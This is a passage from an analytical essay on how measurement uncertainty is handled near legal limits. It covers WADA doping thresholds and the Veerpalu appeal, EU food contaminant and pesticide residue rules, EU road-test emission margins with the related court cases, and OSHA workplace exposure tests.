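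The ski-racing site FasterSkier reports that WADA aimed for 99.99% certainty that a positive result was not false. Strictly, a limit of this kind is meant to ensure that only one clean athlete in 10,000 exceeds it. The figure is not directly comparable with the 95% for salbutamol, which allows for laboratory error and so poses almost no risk to users well below the threshold. A limit taken from the natural range puts every clean athlete who takes the test at risk of a false positive, and at 95% one in 20 of them would exceed it.

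A limit that only one in 10,000 clean athletes would exceed is hard to set, because a sample of 300 will probably include none of them. The statistician has to fit a curve to the data and extend it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under a normal curve, 95% of clean athletes fall below 1.41 and 99.99% below 1.93. Under a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, the figures are 1.45 and 2.42. The limit is therefore about a quarter higher under the lognormal curve, even though the two curves nearly agree over the range where there are data.

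This became the decisive issue in the case of Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals. He gave a blood sample in January 2011, and a laboratory in Cologne found evidence of synthetic growth hormone in it and in the B sample, the part kept for a second test. FIS banned him for three years. Its doping panel thought it could check how the laboratory had carried out the test but could not review a method that WADA had approved.

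Veerpalu appealed. Postimees' *CAS declares the testing method for the detection of human growth hormone* lists his arguments: the decision limits were unreliable, the laboratory was not accredited for the test, the testers had applied it badly, and his own circumstances made a positive result meaningless. In March 2013 CAS held that the test itself was reliable, and AP reported that it also said many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken the hormone. But CAS overturned the ban because FIS had not proved that the decision limits were sound. The arbitrators criticised the size of the reference sample, the exclusion of some data and the evidence for the statistical model.

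FIS had to prove the violation, including that a clean athlete would very rarely get such a result. It lost because it could not defend WADA's statistics, though it had played no part in setting the limits. The arbitrators did not find that the limits were too low or that Veerpalu was clean. CAS banned the German cyclist Patrik Sinkewitz in 2014 after the same test had returned ratios of 2.45 and 2.43, so FasterSkier went too far in thinking that the Veerpalu ruling effectively ended all other prosecutions based on the same test and limits.

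### The presumption that approved limits are valid

WADA changed the burden of proof in the next edition of the Code, which took effect in 2015. Tribunals must now presume that an analytical method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists and it has been peer-reviewed. An athlete can try to rebut the presumption but must first notify WADA, which can join the case and ask a CAS panel to appoint a scientific expert.

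Under this rule, FIS could have relied on the presumption, and Veerpalu would have had to show that the limits were wrong. He might still have succeeded, because his experts had found weaknesses in the studies. But an athlete who can show only that nobody has produced good evidence for a limit would now clearly lose, although this was a reason to acquit before 2015.

Without the presumption, each federation would have to defend the same statistics before each new panel of lawyers, and two panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same limit. But the presumption also weakens the incentive to publish good evidence and puts the greatest burden on athletes, who have the least access to data. For minimum reporting levels, athletes don't even have a right of rebuttal. Duffy and colleagues point out that the Code bars them from challenging WADA's choice of level or arguing that the laboratory's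 estimate may be wrong.

The new Code and laboratory standard, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, keep decision limits and protect laboratories. Under the Code's definition of an international standard, compliance with one is enough to conclude that a laboratory performed the procedures properly. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) also bars third parties from demanding a laboratory's proficiency-test data. WADA derives u_max mostly from these data, so an athlete who suspects that u_max is too small cannot obtain them from the laboratory.

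When WADA changes a decision limit, however, the standard favours the athlete. A lower limit doesn't apply to samples collected before it takes effect, while a higher one applies as soon as WADA approves it. If WADA cut the salbutamol decision limit from 1,200 to 1,100, a reading of 1,150 in a sample collected the day before the change took effect would stay negative. If it approved an increase to 1,300, a reading of 1,250 would become negative at once.

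### Lenient on the number, strict on the substance

An athlete who tests at 1,150 ng/ml of salbutamol gets the benefit of the doubt over the last 150 ng/ml, while an athlete with a tiny amount of a banned steroid has to explain how it got there. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that athletes are better placed to resolve the second doubt than the first. Measurement error arises in the laboratory, and an athlete using an inhaler as the rules allow can do nothing about it, but athletes largely control what goes into their bodies. If federations had to prove intent, nearly every athlete who tested positive could blame a supplement, and federations could rarely show that the athlete was lying.

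This argument is weakened by the fact that athletes don't control everything they swallow. A contaminated medicine can put a banned substance in the urine of even the most careful athlete, and modern instruments detect amounts that earlier ones would have missed. Under strict liability, an athlete who proves a lack of fault can still have the penalty reduced or removed. But proving it may require expert evidence, and Duffy and colleagues note that some athletes cannot afford it.

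A more generous rule for traces would also help some cheats. The same low reading can come from a contaminated tablet, deliberate small doses or the end of a doping cycle, and more accurate tests will not tell them apart. Duffy and colleagues propose that WADA review every substance on the list and decide, with expert advice, whether it needs a decision limit or a minimum reporting level. That seems better than waiting for disputed cases to expose the gaps, provided that WADA publishes the evidence for each level. The levels would determine which athletes are told about a trace and have to explain it, and athletes would have no right to challenge the minimum reporting levels.

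## Contaminants and pesticide residues in food law

The European Union sets maximum levels for contaminants such as lead and maximum residue levels for pesticides, and national authorities enforce them. Food inspectors also have to prove a breach before they reject a consignment, but their allowance can be much larger than in drink-driving or doping cases. For most pesticides, an official laboratory must find more than twice the legal limit.

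### Rejection "beyond reasonable doubt"

The European Commission's *Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* governs official tests for lead, cadmium, mercury and several other contaminants in food. An official takes portions from different places in a lot, such as a delivery of rice, and combines them into a sample. The laboratory reports its result as x ± U, where x is the measured value and U is the expanded uncertainty, equal to twice the standard uncertainty u. The authority rejects the lot only if the result exceeds the legal limit L "beyond reasonable doubt" after allowing for U. In practice this means x − U > L, a proof-of-breach rule.

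The phrase comes from criminal law, but food law requires less confidence than the blood tests described earlier. With k = 2, a lot exactly at the limit has about a 1 in 44 chance of being rejected, while a Swedish driver exactly at the limit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being convicted. The difference is defensible because losing a cargo is less serious than a conviction.

Until 2003, EU member states had no common approach to measurement uncertainty near a legal limit. The European Commission's *Report on the Relationship Between Analytical Results, Measurement Uncertainty, Recovery Factors* (2004) gives the example of a substance with a limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg) and a result of 6.0 ± 2.6 µg/kg. Some countries would report "not less than 3.4" and take no action, while others would act on the 6.0. The Commission recommended that all member states subtract the uncertainty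 from the result, partly because an authority might have to prove the breach in court.

Countries also disagreed about whether to correct for recovery, the share of a substance that the laboratory manages to extract from the food before measuring it. Suppose a laboratory finds 3.5 µg/kg of aflatoxins, which are toxins from mould, in nuts with a limit of 4 µg/kg, and its method recovers 70% of the aflatoxins present. The corrected result is 3.5/0.7, or 5 µg/kg. In the Commission's example, one country reports 3.5 and passes the nuts, while another reports 5 and may reject them.

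Under the 2007 regulation, laboratories must correct for recovery whenever their method includes an extraction step. For metals, which usually need no extraction, they may leave the result uncorrected if they show that the method isn't biased, ideally by testing a reference material of known content. The correction favours neither side, but the allowance for measurement uncertainty (U) can still decide whether a food complies. At such low concentrations the Commission expected U to be about 44% of the result, so the lower end of the range for the nuts would be 2.8 µg/kg, well under the limit.

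Rounding can create a further allowance. Laboratories must report contaminant results to the same number of significant figures as the limit. If the limit is written as 1 mg/kg, a result of 1.4 rounds down to 1 and passes even before the laboratory subtracts the measurement uncertainty, U. If the limit is written as 1.00, the highest result that passes this way is 1.004. The Commission warned in 2004 that officials setting limits might not be aware of this.

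### A cap on laboratory uncertainty

WADA applies the same uncertainty to every laboratory, but food laboratories testing for contaminants subtract their own U. A laboratory with an imprecise method therefore rejects fewer lots. For methods that a laboratory has validated in-house, the European Commission offers two ways to show that they are good enough. The laboratory can meet separate criteria for precision and detection, or it can show that its standard uncertainty is below a maximum:

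Uf = √((LOD/2)² + (αC)²)

Uf is a standard uncertainty, not an expanded one, despite the capital letter. C is the concentration of interest, and LOD is the limit of detection, the smallest amount the laboratory can reliably distinguish from zero. The first term allows for a fixed error, which matters mainly at very low concentrations, and the second allows for an error proportional to the concentration. The factor α falls from 0.2 for concentrations up to 50 µg/kg to 0.1 above 10,000 µg/kg, because low concentrations are harder to measure.

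For a food with a lead limit of 100 µg/kg, the regulation requires a detection limit of 6 µg/kg or less, and α is 0.18. The maximum standard uncertainty at the limit is then √(3² + 18²), or about 18 µg/kg. The permitted uncertainty grows with the reading, so a laboratory using all of it could reject a batch only if the reading was above about 157 µg/kg. A laboratory with a standard uncertainty of 9% could reject one above about 122 µg/kg. The cap limits the differences between laboratories, but a reading of 140 µg/kg would still lead to rejection by the second laboratory and acceptance by the first.

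It also does nothing about laboratories that overstate their accuracy. In 2004, the European Commission was concerned that some laboratories reported unrealistically small uncertainties. A laboratory that does this subtracts too little from its measurement, and the trader bears the risk.

### The 50% default for pesticides

For pesticides, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026) makes binding a practice that official laboratories already followed under guidance. When a reading exceeds the limit, the laboratory and the authority must use a fixed expanded uncertainty of 50% of the reading, or 20% for copper. The regulation was adopted on 1 April 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027.

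The lot again fails only if x − U > L. Since U is 50% of the reading, not of the limit, the lot fails only if x − 0.5x > L, or x > 2L. The regulation gives the example of a limit of 1 and a reading of 2.2. Subtracting 1.1 leaves 1.1, which is above the limit, so the lot fails. A reading of 2.0 would leave exactly 1.0, and the lot would pass. For copper, the lot fails only if the reading is more than 1.25 times the limit.

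The European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis*, the guidance on which the new regulation draws, bases the 50% on European proficiency tests and puts the confidence that a failed lot really exceeds the limit at 97.5% or more. A trader whose lot is exactly at the limit is much better protected than that figure suggests. If readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25% of the true value, a reading of twice the limit is four standard deviations above the true value, and the chance of a higher one is about 1 in 30,000. That chance would be greater if the errors had a longer upper tail.

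The table shows the chance of rejection for lots with different true levels. The middle column is for a laboratory twice as precise as the default assumes, and the last shows the chance if authorities took readings at face value.

| True level as a multiple of the limit | 50% allowance, laboratory's own U is 50% | 50% allowance, laboratory's own U is 25% | No allowance, laboratory's own U is 50% |
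|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.003% | almost nil | 50% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 3.0 | 91% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

A food lot with 1.5 times the permitted residue usually passes. Better measurement helps catch only lots with more than twice the permitted amount. As with WADA's common figure, it doesn't help catch small breaches.

Each laboratory must show that its own U for the method, the pesticide and the type of food is no larger than the default. Otherwise, subtracting the default might not be enough to prove a breach. If a laboratory's true U were 70%, the range around its reading of 2.2 would extend down to 0.66, and the lot might well be legal, but subtracting the default 50% would lead to its rejection. Under the guidance, laboratories with poor proficiency results or unusually variable readings should consider a larger figure.

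A single percentage also does not account for higher concentrations being easier to measure. In 2004 the European Commission expected an expanded uncertainty of 44% below 100 µg/kg, 32% at 1 mg/kg and 22% at 10 mg/kg. The default is close to the expected uncertainty for traces but more than double it for residues of 10 mg/kg. But it gives traders the same decision limit in every country, as the Commission intended.

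The default 50% uncertainty doesn't cover every source of error. The guidance leaves out sampling variation because the law treats the sample as representative of the whole lot. It also lets laboratories skip the recovery correction when the average bias is below 20% and their own expanded uncertainty stays within the default. If a residue is at 2.3 times the limit and a laboratory recovers 85% of it, the laboratory will report an average of 1.96 times the limit, and the lot will pass.

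### A smaller allowance for acute hazards

The authority may reduce the allowance for measurement uncertainty, U, when a residue could harm somebody who eats a lot of the food in a short time. For many pesticides, toxicologists set an acute reference dose, the most a person can consume in a day without a significant health risk. The authority estimates short-term intake from the level found in the sample. If the estimate exceeds the acute reference dose, the European Commission permits a lower U "as a precautionary measure". The authority may use a lower coverage factor, the laboratory's own estimate of U if there is good evidence for it, or both.

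With a limit of 1 and a reading of 1.5, subtracting the default allowance of 50% leaves 0.75, and the lot passes. If the laboratory can show that its own expanded uncertainty (U) is 25%, the allowance falls to 0.375, which leaves 1.125, and the lot fails. At a reading of 1.3, the lot would still pass with the laboratory's own U, because subtracting it leaves 0.975. But if the authority also lowered the coverage factor (k) from 2 to 1.645, it would subtract only about 0.27, leaving 1.03, and could reject the lot.

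The benefit of the doubt therefore shrinks as the hazard grows. Serious harm to consumers is a reason to lower k, whereas in OIML's speeding example the serious consequence for the driver was a reason to raise it. The authority still has the burden of proof and must find a reading above the limit. The smaller allowance is optional and the regulation sets no minimum for k, so two countries could decide differently about the same dangerous lot.

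Some countries have gone further with bacteria and given the trader no benefit of the doubt. The European Commission noted in 2004 that these countries would treat food as non-compliant if there was any possibility, however remote, that it contained pathogens.

### Exceedances without legal consequences

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes the results of official pesticide tests every year. It counts samples over the limit separately from "non-compliant" samples, which are still over the limit after measurement uncertainty is subtracted. The last column of the table is calculated from the newest counts, published in *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues, 2026).

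| Programme | Samples | Over the limit | Non-compliant | Share of exceedances not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All national programmes | 86,449 | 2,858 (3.3%) | 1,591 (1.8%) | 44% |
| Random sampling (included above) | 9,842 | 234 (2.4%) | 113 (1.2%) | 52% |
| Extra checks on suspect imports | 39,433 | 2,170 (5.5%) | 1,403 (3.6%) | 35% |

In the national programmes, 1,267 samples were over the limit without legal consequences. In EFSA's 2022 data, 3.7% of 110,829 samples were over the limit and 2.2% were non-compliant. These rates may only appear to have fallen since then, because EFSA now excludes import checks from the national figures. With those checks included, 4.0% of samples in 2024 were over the limit and 2.4% were non-compliant.

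The share of over-limit samples that lead to no enforcement varies from year to year. *The 2020 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Carrasco Cabrera and Medina Pastor, 2022) counted 4,475 samples over the limit, of which 3,156 led to sanctions or other enforcement and 29% did not. The share depends on both the size of the allowance and how many readings are only a little over the limit.

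The share of exceedances classed as non-compliant also varies between foods. In EFSA's previous annual report, 48 samples of food for infants and young children were over the limit but only nine were non-compliant, according to Food Safety News' *EFSA report details pesticide residue situation* (2025). For honey, 30 samples were over the limit and 21 were non-compliant. About four in five of the exceedances in baby food were therefore not classed as non-compliant, although its limits are especially strict, generally 0.01 mg/kg. Many of these cases involved chlorate, which probably came from disinfectants used in food production, not from pesticides.

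Some of these samples were within the limit. With a standard uncertainty of 25% and no other information, a reading of 1.1 times the limit means a 64% chance that the true level exceeds it, and a reading of 1.5 times the limit means a 91% chance. Both chances are lower in practice because most lots comply, but the authorities are probably letting many real breaches pass to avoid a small number of wrongful rejections.

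### Tests by food businesses

Food businesses also test their own goods, but neither the Commission's 2004 report nor the two regulations set a rule for those tests. The report's recommendations are for enforcement authorities, and the regulations cover official controls. A supplier who followed ISO's principle for machine parts would add the uncertainty U to the reading x, where inspectors subtract it, because the supplier wants to show that the goods comply. With a U of 50%, x + 0.5x must be no more than the limit L, so the reading must be no more than two thirds of the limit.

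The doubtful zone would then run from 0.67 to 2 times the limit. A careful exporter would hold back a lot with a reading in this range, while an inspector would let it through. The exporter has some reason to be careful, since the European Commission expected authorities to look more closely at future samples when a result was just under the limit. A buyer may also demand a margin in the contract.

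But under the inspectors' rule, a less careful exporter has little reason to do the same. A lot with a true level of 1.6 times the limit has about an 84% chance of passing an official test in a laboratory whose expanded uncertainty (U) is 50%. An exporter who tests before shipping can know this, but is still legally bound by the limit.

### Consumer objections and the purpose of residue limits

Consumers may reasonably object to the sale of food with a reading of 1.9 when the limit is 1. They may also find the official compliance rates misleading. The European Commission (2026) put compliance in the national programmes at 98.2% in a letter to the consumer group foodwatch, which had complained about pesticide residues in everyday foods in general, not about the allowance. That figure counts samples that exceeded the limit by less than the allowance as compliant. Counting them as non-compliant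 would lower it to 96.7%. The letter does give both exceedance rates.

Medina Pastor and colleagues explain that a pesticide residue limit is the highest residue tolerated when a farmer uses the pesticide according to good agricultural practice, and that regulators approve it only after assessing the risk to consumers. The limit isn't the point at which food becomes toxic. Health-based values such as the acute reference dose are separate, and toxicologists usually derive them by dividing a dose that caused no observed harm in animals by 100. A reading above the residue limit may therefore suggest that a farmer sprayed too much or too late without suggesting that the food is dangerous.

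Another argument against a proof-of-compliance rule is that requiring readings below two thirds of the limit would penalise farmers who had followed the instructions, if good practice can leave a residue close to the limit.

The reply is persuasive for a single pesticide with a limit far below any harmful dose, but weaker for combinations. Inspectors compare each pesticide with its own limit and subtract the allowance from each result, so a batch with five residues, each measured at 1.8 times its limit, would pass. The European Commission told foodwatch that member states were still testing a method for assessing combined effects.

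The defence that limits record good spraying practice doesn't work for contaminants such as lead and mercury, because farmers don't spray them on crops. Authorities still subtract the measurement uncertainty, U, from readings of these metals, and the 2007 regulation has no exception like the one for acute pesticide hazards. A better defence for metals is that laboratories usually measure them more accurately than a 50% allowance would imply, so a smaller allowance is enough to prove a breach.

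## Measurement margins in road tests of vehicle emissions

EU food inspectors subtract an allowance from each reading, but for road tests of cars the European Commission added one to the limit. At first it let a car's reading exceed the legal limit for nitrogen oxides by up to 110%. Part of that allowance covered the errors of portable instruments, but more than half gave manufacturers time to build cleaner cars.

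### From the laboratory to the road

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. The emission test for approval used to take place only in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Under the Euro 6 standard, a diesel car may emit at most 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. On the road, the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times the limit, according to Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018), in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*. Emissions relative to the limit had risen as the limits fell, since diesels built to the Euro 3 limit of 500 mg/km had emitted about twice that amount.

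One reason was that the laboratory test was unlike real driving. Another was defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside test conditions. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had installed software that switched the controls on during a laboratory test and off afterwards, as MRF's *EU-Domstolens dom af 13. januar 2022* (2022), a Danish case note, explains. No allowance for measurement error would have exposed this, because even a perfect laboratory measurement would not have shown what the car emitted elsewhere.

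The Commission had started work on a road test before the Volkswagen scandal. It set up a working group in January 2011, and member states voted for the basic procedure in May 2015, a few months before the news broke. They voted on the NOx limits for the test in October, after the news broke.

In a road test, technicians fit the car with portable instruments and drive it for 90 to 120 minutes. Every second, analysers measure the concentration of NOx in the exhaust and a flow meter measures the exhaust flow. Multiplying the two gives the mass of NOx emitted in that second. The technicians add up these masses and divide the total by the distance driven.

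### Two allowances in one factor

A car's reading may not exceed the legal limit multiplied by a conformity factor. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) set a factor of 2.1 for the first stage, which began in September 2017, and planned a factor of 1.5 from January 2020. With a limit of 80 mg/km, a car could pass with a reading of up to 168 mg/km in the first stage and 120 mg/km in the second. In the terms used for drink-driving, 80 is the limit and 168 or 120 is the decision limit.

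According to the regulation, the first factor was meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually, and the second required full compliance with the limit of 80 mg/km, plus a margin for the extra uncertainty of portable instruments. If half the limit was the right size for that margin, 40 of the 88 mg/km that the first factor added were for measurement uncertainty and the other 48 were leniency. British speeding thresholds also combine an allowance for measurement uncertainty with leniency.

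The margin covers only the uncertainty that portable instruments add beyond that of laboratory instruments. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, took the view that the Euro 6 limit already allows for laboratory error. A margin for the portable instruments' whole error would therefore have given manufacturers that allowance twice.

The margin of 0.5 was generous even for measurement uncertainty alone. The Joint Research Centre's *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* (2015), a presentation from early October, put the extra uncertainty at no more than 30%, or about 25 mg/km. By the end of the month, member states had voted for 50%. *Real driving emissions* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) breaks this figure down into 0.1 for the instrument errors that the rules permit, 0.2 for analyser drift and another 0.2 for worst-case drift, to cover large engines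 and drift that sets in at the start of a trip. The 2015 presentation, however, had suggested that the worst case might be a gradual drift to only half the permitted maximum.

The JRC also considered the uncertainty that comes from testing a car on a single trip, which could justify a lower factor. A trip covers only some driving conditions, so a dirty car may pass because the trip missed those in which it pollutes most. An unusually demanding trip could instead make a clean car fail. The margin that the Commission adopted covers only instrument error.

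### How the JRC calculated the margin

An analyser drifts when its reading for clean gas moves away from zero. Technicians check that reading before and after the trip, and the rules allow a difference of up to 5 parts per million (ppm). But two checks can't show when the drift occurred. In one JRC example, a car emitted 95 mg/km in a half-hour laboratory test. A drift of 5 ppm from the first second would have added 13 mg/km to the result, while a drift that built up steadily to 5 ppm would have added 7.4 mg/km.

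In its 2017 review, the JRC treated the other main errors as independent and combined them by adding their squares. It assumed 10% for the flow meter, 5.1% for the two gas analysers together and 4% for the distance:

√(10² + 5.1² + 4²) ≈ 11.9%

It then added 3% for imperfect timing between the instruments and subtracted about 3% for the laboratory's own uncertainty. That left about 12%, or 9.5 mg/km at the limit. Finally, it added 10 mg/km for gradual drift, or 25 mg/km for immediate drift that affected a large engine or a trip in town. The total was 19.5 or 34.5 mg/km, a margin of 0.24 or 0.43 times the limit. These are expanded uncertainties, because the calculation starts mostly from the largest errors the rules permit.

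In 2018 the Commission chose 0.43, the top of the range, and the factor of 1.5 never took effect. The JRC had no data to show which pattern of drift was more realistic. But the average drift in 384 checks was close to zero, so the analysers had no general tendency to read too high. Giechaskiel and colleagues counted only upward drift to make sure that no car would fail because of it. That aim is reasonable, but it is a choice about whom to protect, even though it appears as part of a technical estimate.

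The 10% figure for the flow meter was also cautious. It came from comparisons with other instruments that might have been just as inaccurate. When one manufacturer checked 44 meters against a reliable standard after a year's use, their errors were below 4% except when the engine was idling. Using 4% would have reduced the margin only from 0.43 to about 0.39, whereas assuming gradual drift reduced it to 0.24.

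The German car industry funded a study by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that also suggested a figure near the bottom of the range. It found that drift accounted for only about 4 mg/km on the road. The total was 28 mg/km, but this was the largest difference between two portable instruments, both of which could be wrong. Giechaskiel and colleagues advise dividing such a figure by the square root of 2, which gives about 20 mg/km, or a quarter of the limit.

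### From 0.43 to 0.10

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) next tested the drift assumption directly in the road tests behind *Real Driving Emissions* (2020). Technicians checked the zero reading every 10 or 20 minutes on instruments from four manufacturers. They found no systematic drift, and on most trips the NOx reading drifted by less than 3 ppm. The tests did not show the worst-case drift behind the 0.43 margin, and the JRC proposed a margin of 0.32.

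A third review, based on more than 550 tests, proposed a margin of 0.23. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) attributes the reduction to a smaller flow meter error in town driving, 7.5% instead of 10%, and to a new treatment of drift. Because drift was random, the JRC no longer simply added it to the other errors. Errors of 12% and 19%, for example, make 31% when added but only about 22% when combined as independent errors.

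The table shows the margin at each step (the conformity factor minus 1) and the highest reading a diesel car could have and still pass.

| Step | Margin | Highest passing reading (mg/km) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, from September 2017 | 1.10, including time to adapt | 168 | Applied |
| Original plan for January 2020 | 0.50 | 120 | Replaced before it took effect |
| Second stage, from January 2020 | 0.43 | 114.4 | Applied |
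| JRC review published in 2020 | 0.32 | 105.6 | Proposed |
| JRC review published in 2021 | 0.23 | 98.4 | Proposed |
| Euro 6e, adopted in August 2022 | 0.10 | 88 | Adopted |

In 2021 the JRC described how the margin could fall to 0.10. Regulators would have to cut the permitted drift from 5 to 3 ppm, which the instruments already met in more than 94% of tests, take account of the drift found in each test, and tighten the requirements for flow meters. Under Euro 6e the Commission adopted 0.10 for NOx and 0.34 for the number of particles, according to DieselNet's reference page on the road test, *EU*. It also renamed the conformity factors as error margins. A United Nations regulation published in 2024 uses the same two values. Euro 7, the next EU standard, keeps the limit of 80 mg/km for diesel cars and leaves the detailed test procedures to the Commission.

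A percentage margin can be too small for petrol cars, which have a limit of 60 mg/km, because drift adds roughly the same number of milligrams whatever the limit is. With worst-case drift, the JRC calculated an uncertainty of 31.5 mg/km for a petrol car at its limit, but a 43% margin allowed only 26 mg/km. American regulators saw the same effect when truck limits fell. They cut the fixed amount they add to the limit from 600 to 200 milligrams per kilowatt-hour, but it still grew from about 23% of the standard to more than 60%.

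The same margin applies to every portable instrument, just as the same decision limit applies to every anti-doping laboratory. SIST's *Road Vehicles* (2021), a European standard, describes an alternative procedure that gives each piece of equipment its own margin. If regulators used that procedure to decide whether a car passes, the same reading could pass with one instrument and fail with another, as happens with lead in food.

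### The case brought by Paris, Brussels and Madrid

The three cities asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors. They argued that the Commission had weakened the Euro 6 limit, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) had set by legislation. The Commission had the power to set test procedures and change non-essential parts of the law.

In December 2018 the General Court of the European Union ruled for the cities. According to its *Press Release No 198/18* (2018), the main reason was that the NOx limits are an essential element of the law and apply in real driving, so the Commission could not amend them by multiplying them by a factor. The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the Euro 6 standard. The first reason seems to rule out any factor above 1 that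 the Commission set on its own, while the second depends on the size of the factor.

To avoid legal uncertainty, the court's judgment kept the factors in force until twelve months after the appeal period expired or an appeal failed. Germany, Hungary and the Commission all appealed.

In June 2019, the Commission proposed that Parliament and the Council write the conformity factors into the law. Parliament wanted to abolish the factors by 30 September 2022 and use the raw readings. The Council replied that portable instruments were still inaccurate and opposed phasing out the factors without scientific evidence. The two sides had not agreed by April 2021. Ondřej Knotek, a member of Parliament, proposed separating the conformity factor from the error margin, because carmakers are responsible for the car and other companies for the instruments (*3 Amendments of Ondřej KNOTEK related to 2019/0101(COD)*).

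In June 2021 Advocate General Bobek advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeals. He agreed with the General Court that the Commission had unlawfully altered the limits, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 102/21* (2021) reports. In January 2022 the Court of Justice instead set aside the General Court's judgment and dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible.

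The ruling depended on whether the cities had the right to sue. A local authority can challenge an EU measure of this kind only if the measure directly affects its legal position. The General Court had thought that the directive on vehicle approval prevented cities from banning approved cars from their streets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), the directive governs access to the market and does not stop cities from restricting local traffic to protect the environment. The factors therefore did not directly concern the cities.

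The cities lost the case but learned that they could keep approved cars off their streets. The General Court's annulment no longer has any effect, but the Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors, so it did not reject the General Court's reasoning on that question.

### Instrument error or a higher limit to build to

Manufacturers can argue that a car that meets the limit should not fail because of an error in someone else's instrument. If authorities took readings at face value, a car that truly emitted the limit of 80 mg/km would fail half the time. If the JRC's figure of 23% is the expanded uncertainty with k = 2, the standard uncertainty at the limit is 9.2 mg/km. The same car would then fail about 2% of the time with a margin of 0.23, and about once in 11,000 tests with a margin of 0.43. The argument therefore justifies a margin, but it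 no longer justified one as large as 0.43 once the JRC had better data on drift.

It also assumes that the authority has to prove a breach. A manufacturer applying for approval is asking for permission to sell a car, and under ISO's rule for machine parts it would have to prove compliance. With an allowance of 18 mg/km, the car's reading could then be no higher than 62 mg/km. Breton (2021), in *Reply Letter from Cssr Breton*, cites road tests by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, of four cars approved under the newer rules. The readings were 9, 47, 54 and 70 mg/km, all below the limit, but the last car would fail if the manufacturer had to prove compliance. Four cars are too few to show how the whole market would have done.

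Critics reply that engineers can design cars to the higher figure. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calls the margin a "licence to pollute". Carmakers know the decision limit and can test a model many times before they submit it, whereas drivers seldom know how close they are to the alcohol limit. On the same assumption about uncertainty, a car that truly emits 100 mg/km, a quarter more than the law allows, would pass about 96% of the time at a decision limit of 120. A car that truly emits 140 would pass about as often under the first factor.

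In the regulation that lowered the road factor to 1.43, the European Commission (2018) recognised a similar risk in laboratory tests, warning that manufacturers should not exploit the tolerances those tests need. The rules for road tests provide a partial safeguard by letting a manufacturer declare a maximum below the legal limit. If later tests exceed that maximum plus the margin, the manufacturer must take corrective action. But a manufacturer that wants to use the whole margin need not declare a lower maximum.

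Whether designers used the margin is less clear. Transport & Environment's analysis of carmakers' data found that 87% of cars met the limit without it. This supports the group's view that most manufacturers didn't need the margin, but it also suggests that most weren't designing cars to use it. The other 13% may have included both cars that exceeded the limit and cars that met it but were measured too high. Repeated tests of the same model with different instruments could distinguish the two, because random errors would average out but a real excess would remain.

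In another analysis, Transport & Environment counted eight road tests with readings above 80 mg/km for the whole trip, and 37 when it also counted readings for the urban part. Volvo had 11 urban readings above the limit, Hyundai-Kia nine and Ford six. Urban readings above the limit matter because NOx does much of its harm in city air. They are also the hardest to interpret, because flow meters are least accurate at low flow and the same measurement drift can add more milligrams per kilometre in slow traffic.

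The critics have a better case against the factor of 2.1, since no estimate of instrument error came near 110%. A period of adjustment may have been sensible when many diesels emitted several times the limit. But the Commission could have given manufacturers more time by publishing a temporary allowance separate from the measurement margin. Parliament and the public could then have debated how much extra pollution to tolerate, and for how long, without also having to judge the accuracy of the instruments.

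## Three result zones in workplace exposure monitoring

Employers must keep workers' exposure to many airborne chemicals and dusts below legal limits, most of which apply to the average concentration over an eight-hour shift. To measure exposure, an inspector or a hygienist (a specialist in workplace exposure) fits a worker with a small pump that draws air from near the nose and mouth through a filter or tube. A laboratory then analyses the collected material. The reading contains instrument error, as in the other fields, but it also covers only one worker on one day.

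Exposure varies between people with the same job because they work in slightly different ways, and each person's exposure changes from shift to shift with production, ventilation and the weather. Leidel, Busch and Lynch (1977) warn in the *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual*, published by the US government's workplace health research institute (NIOSH), that these fluctuations often exceed sampling and analysis errors by a factor of 10 or 20.

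*Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022), by the British Occupational Hygiene Society and its Dutch counterpart, gives an example from a cotton mill. From 26 measurements in the weaving sheds, a hygienist would estimate that 95% of exposures were below 1.38 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³), and could be 95% confident that the true figure was below 1.98. With only seven of those measurements, picked at random, the estimate rises to 1.77 and the upper bound to 6.9. If the limit were 1.7, a hygienist could not tell from the seven measurements whether the highest exposures were close to the limit or four times as high.

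### The inspector's test for one shift

An inspector doesn't need to know about other days, because the limit applies to every shift and one breach is enough. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (the Occupational Safety and Health Administration), therefore allows only for errors in sampling and analysis. Its technical manual, last updated in September 2023, still uses the scheme that Leidel and colleagues set out. The inspector divides the eight-hour average by the limit to get a ratio, Y, and then adds and subtracts the "sampling and analytical error" (SAE), an allowance with one-sided 95% confidence:

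- If Y − SAE is above 1, there is a violation.
- If Y + SAE is 1 or less, there is no violation.
- Otherwise the result is a "possible overexposure".

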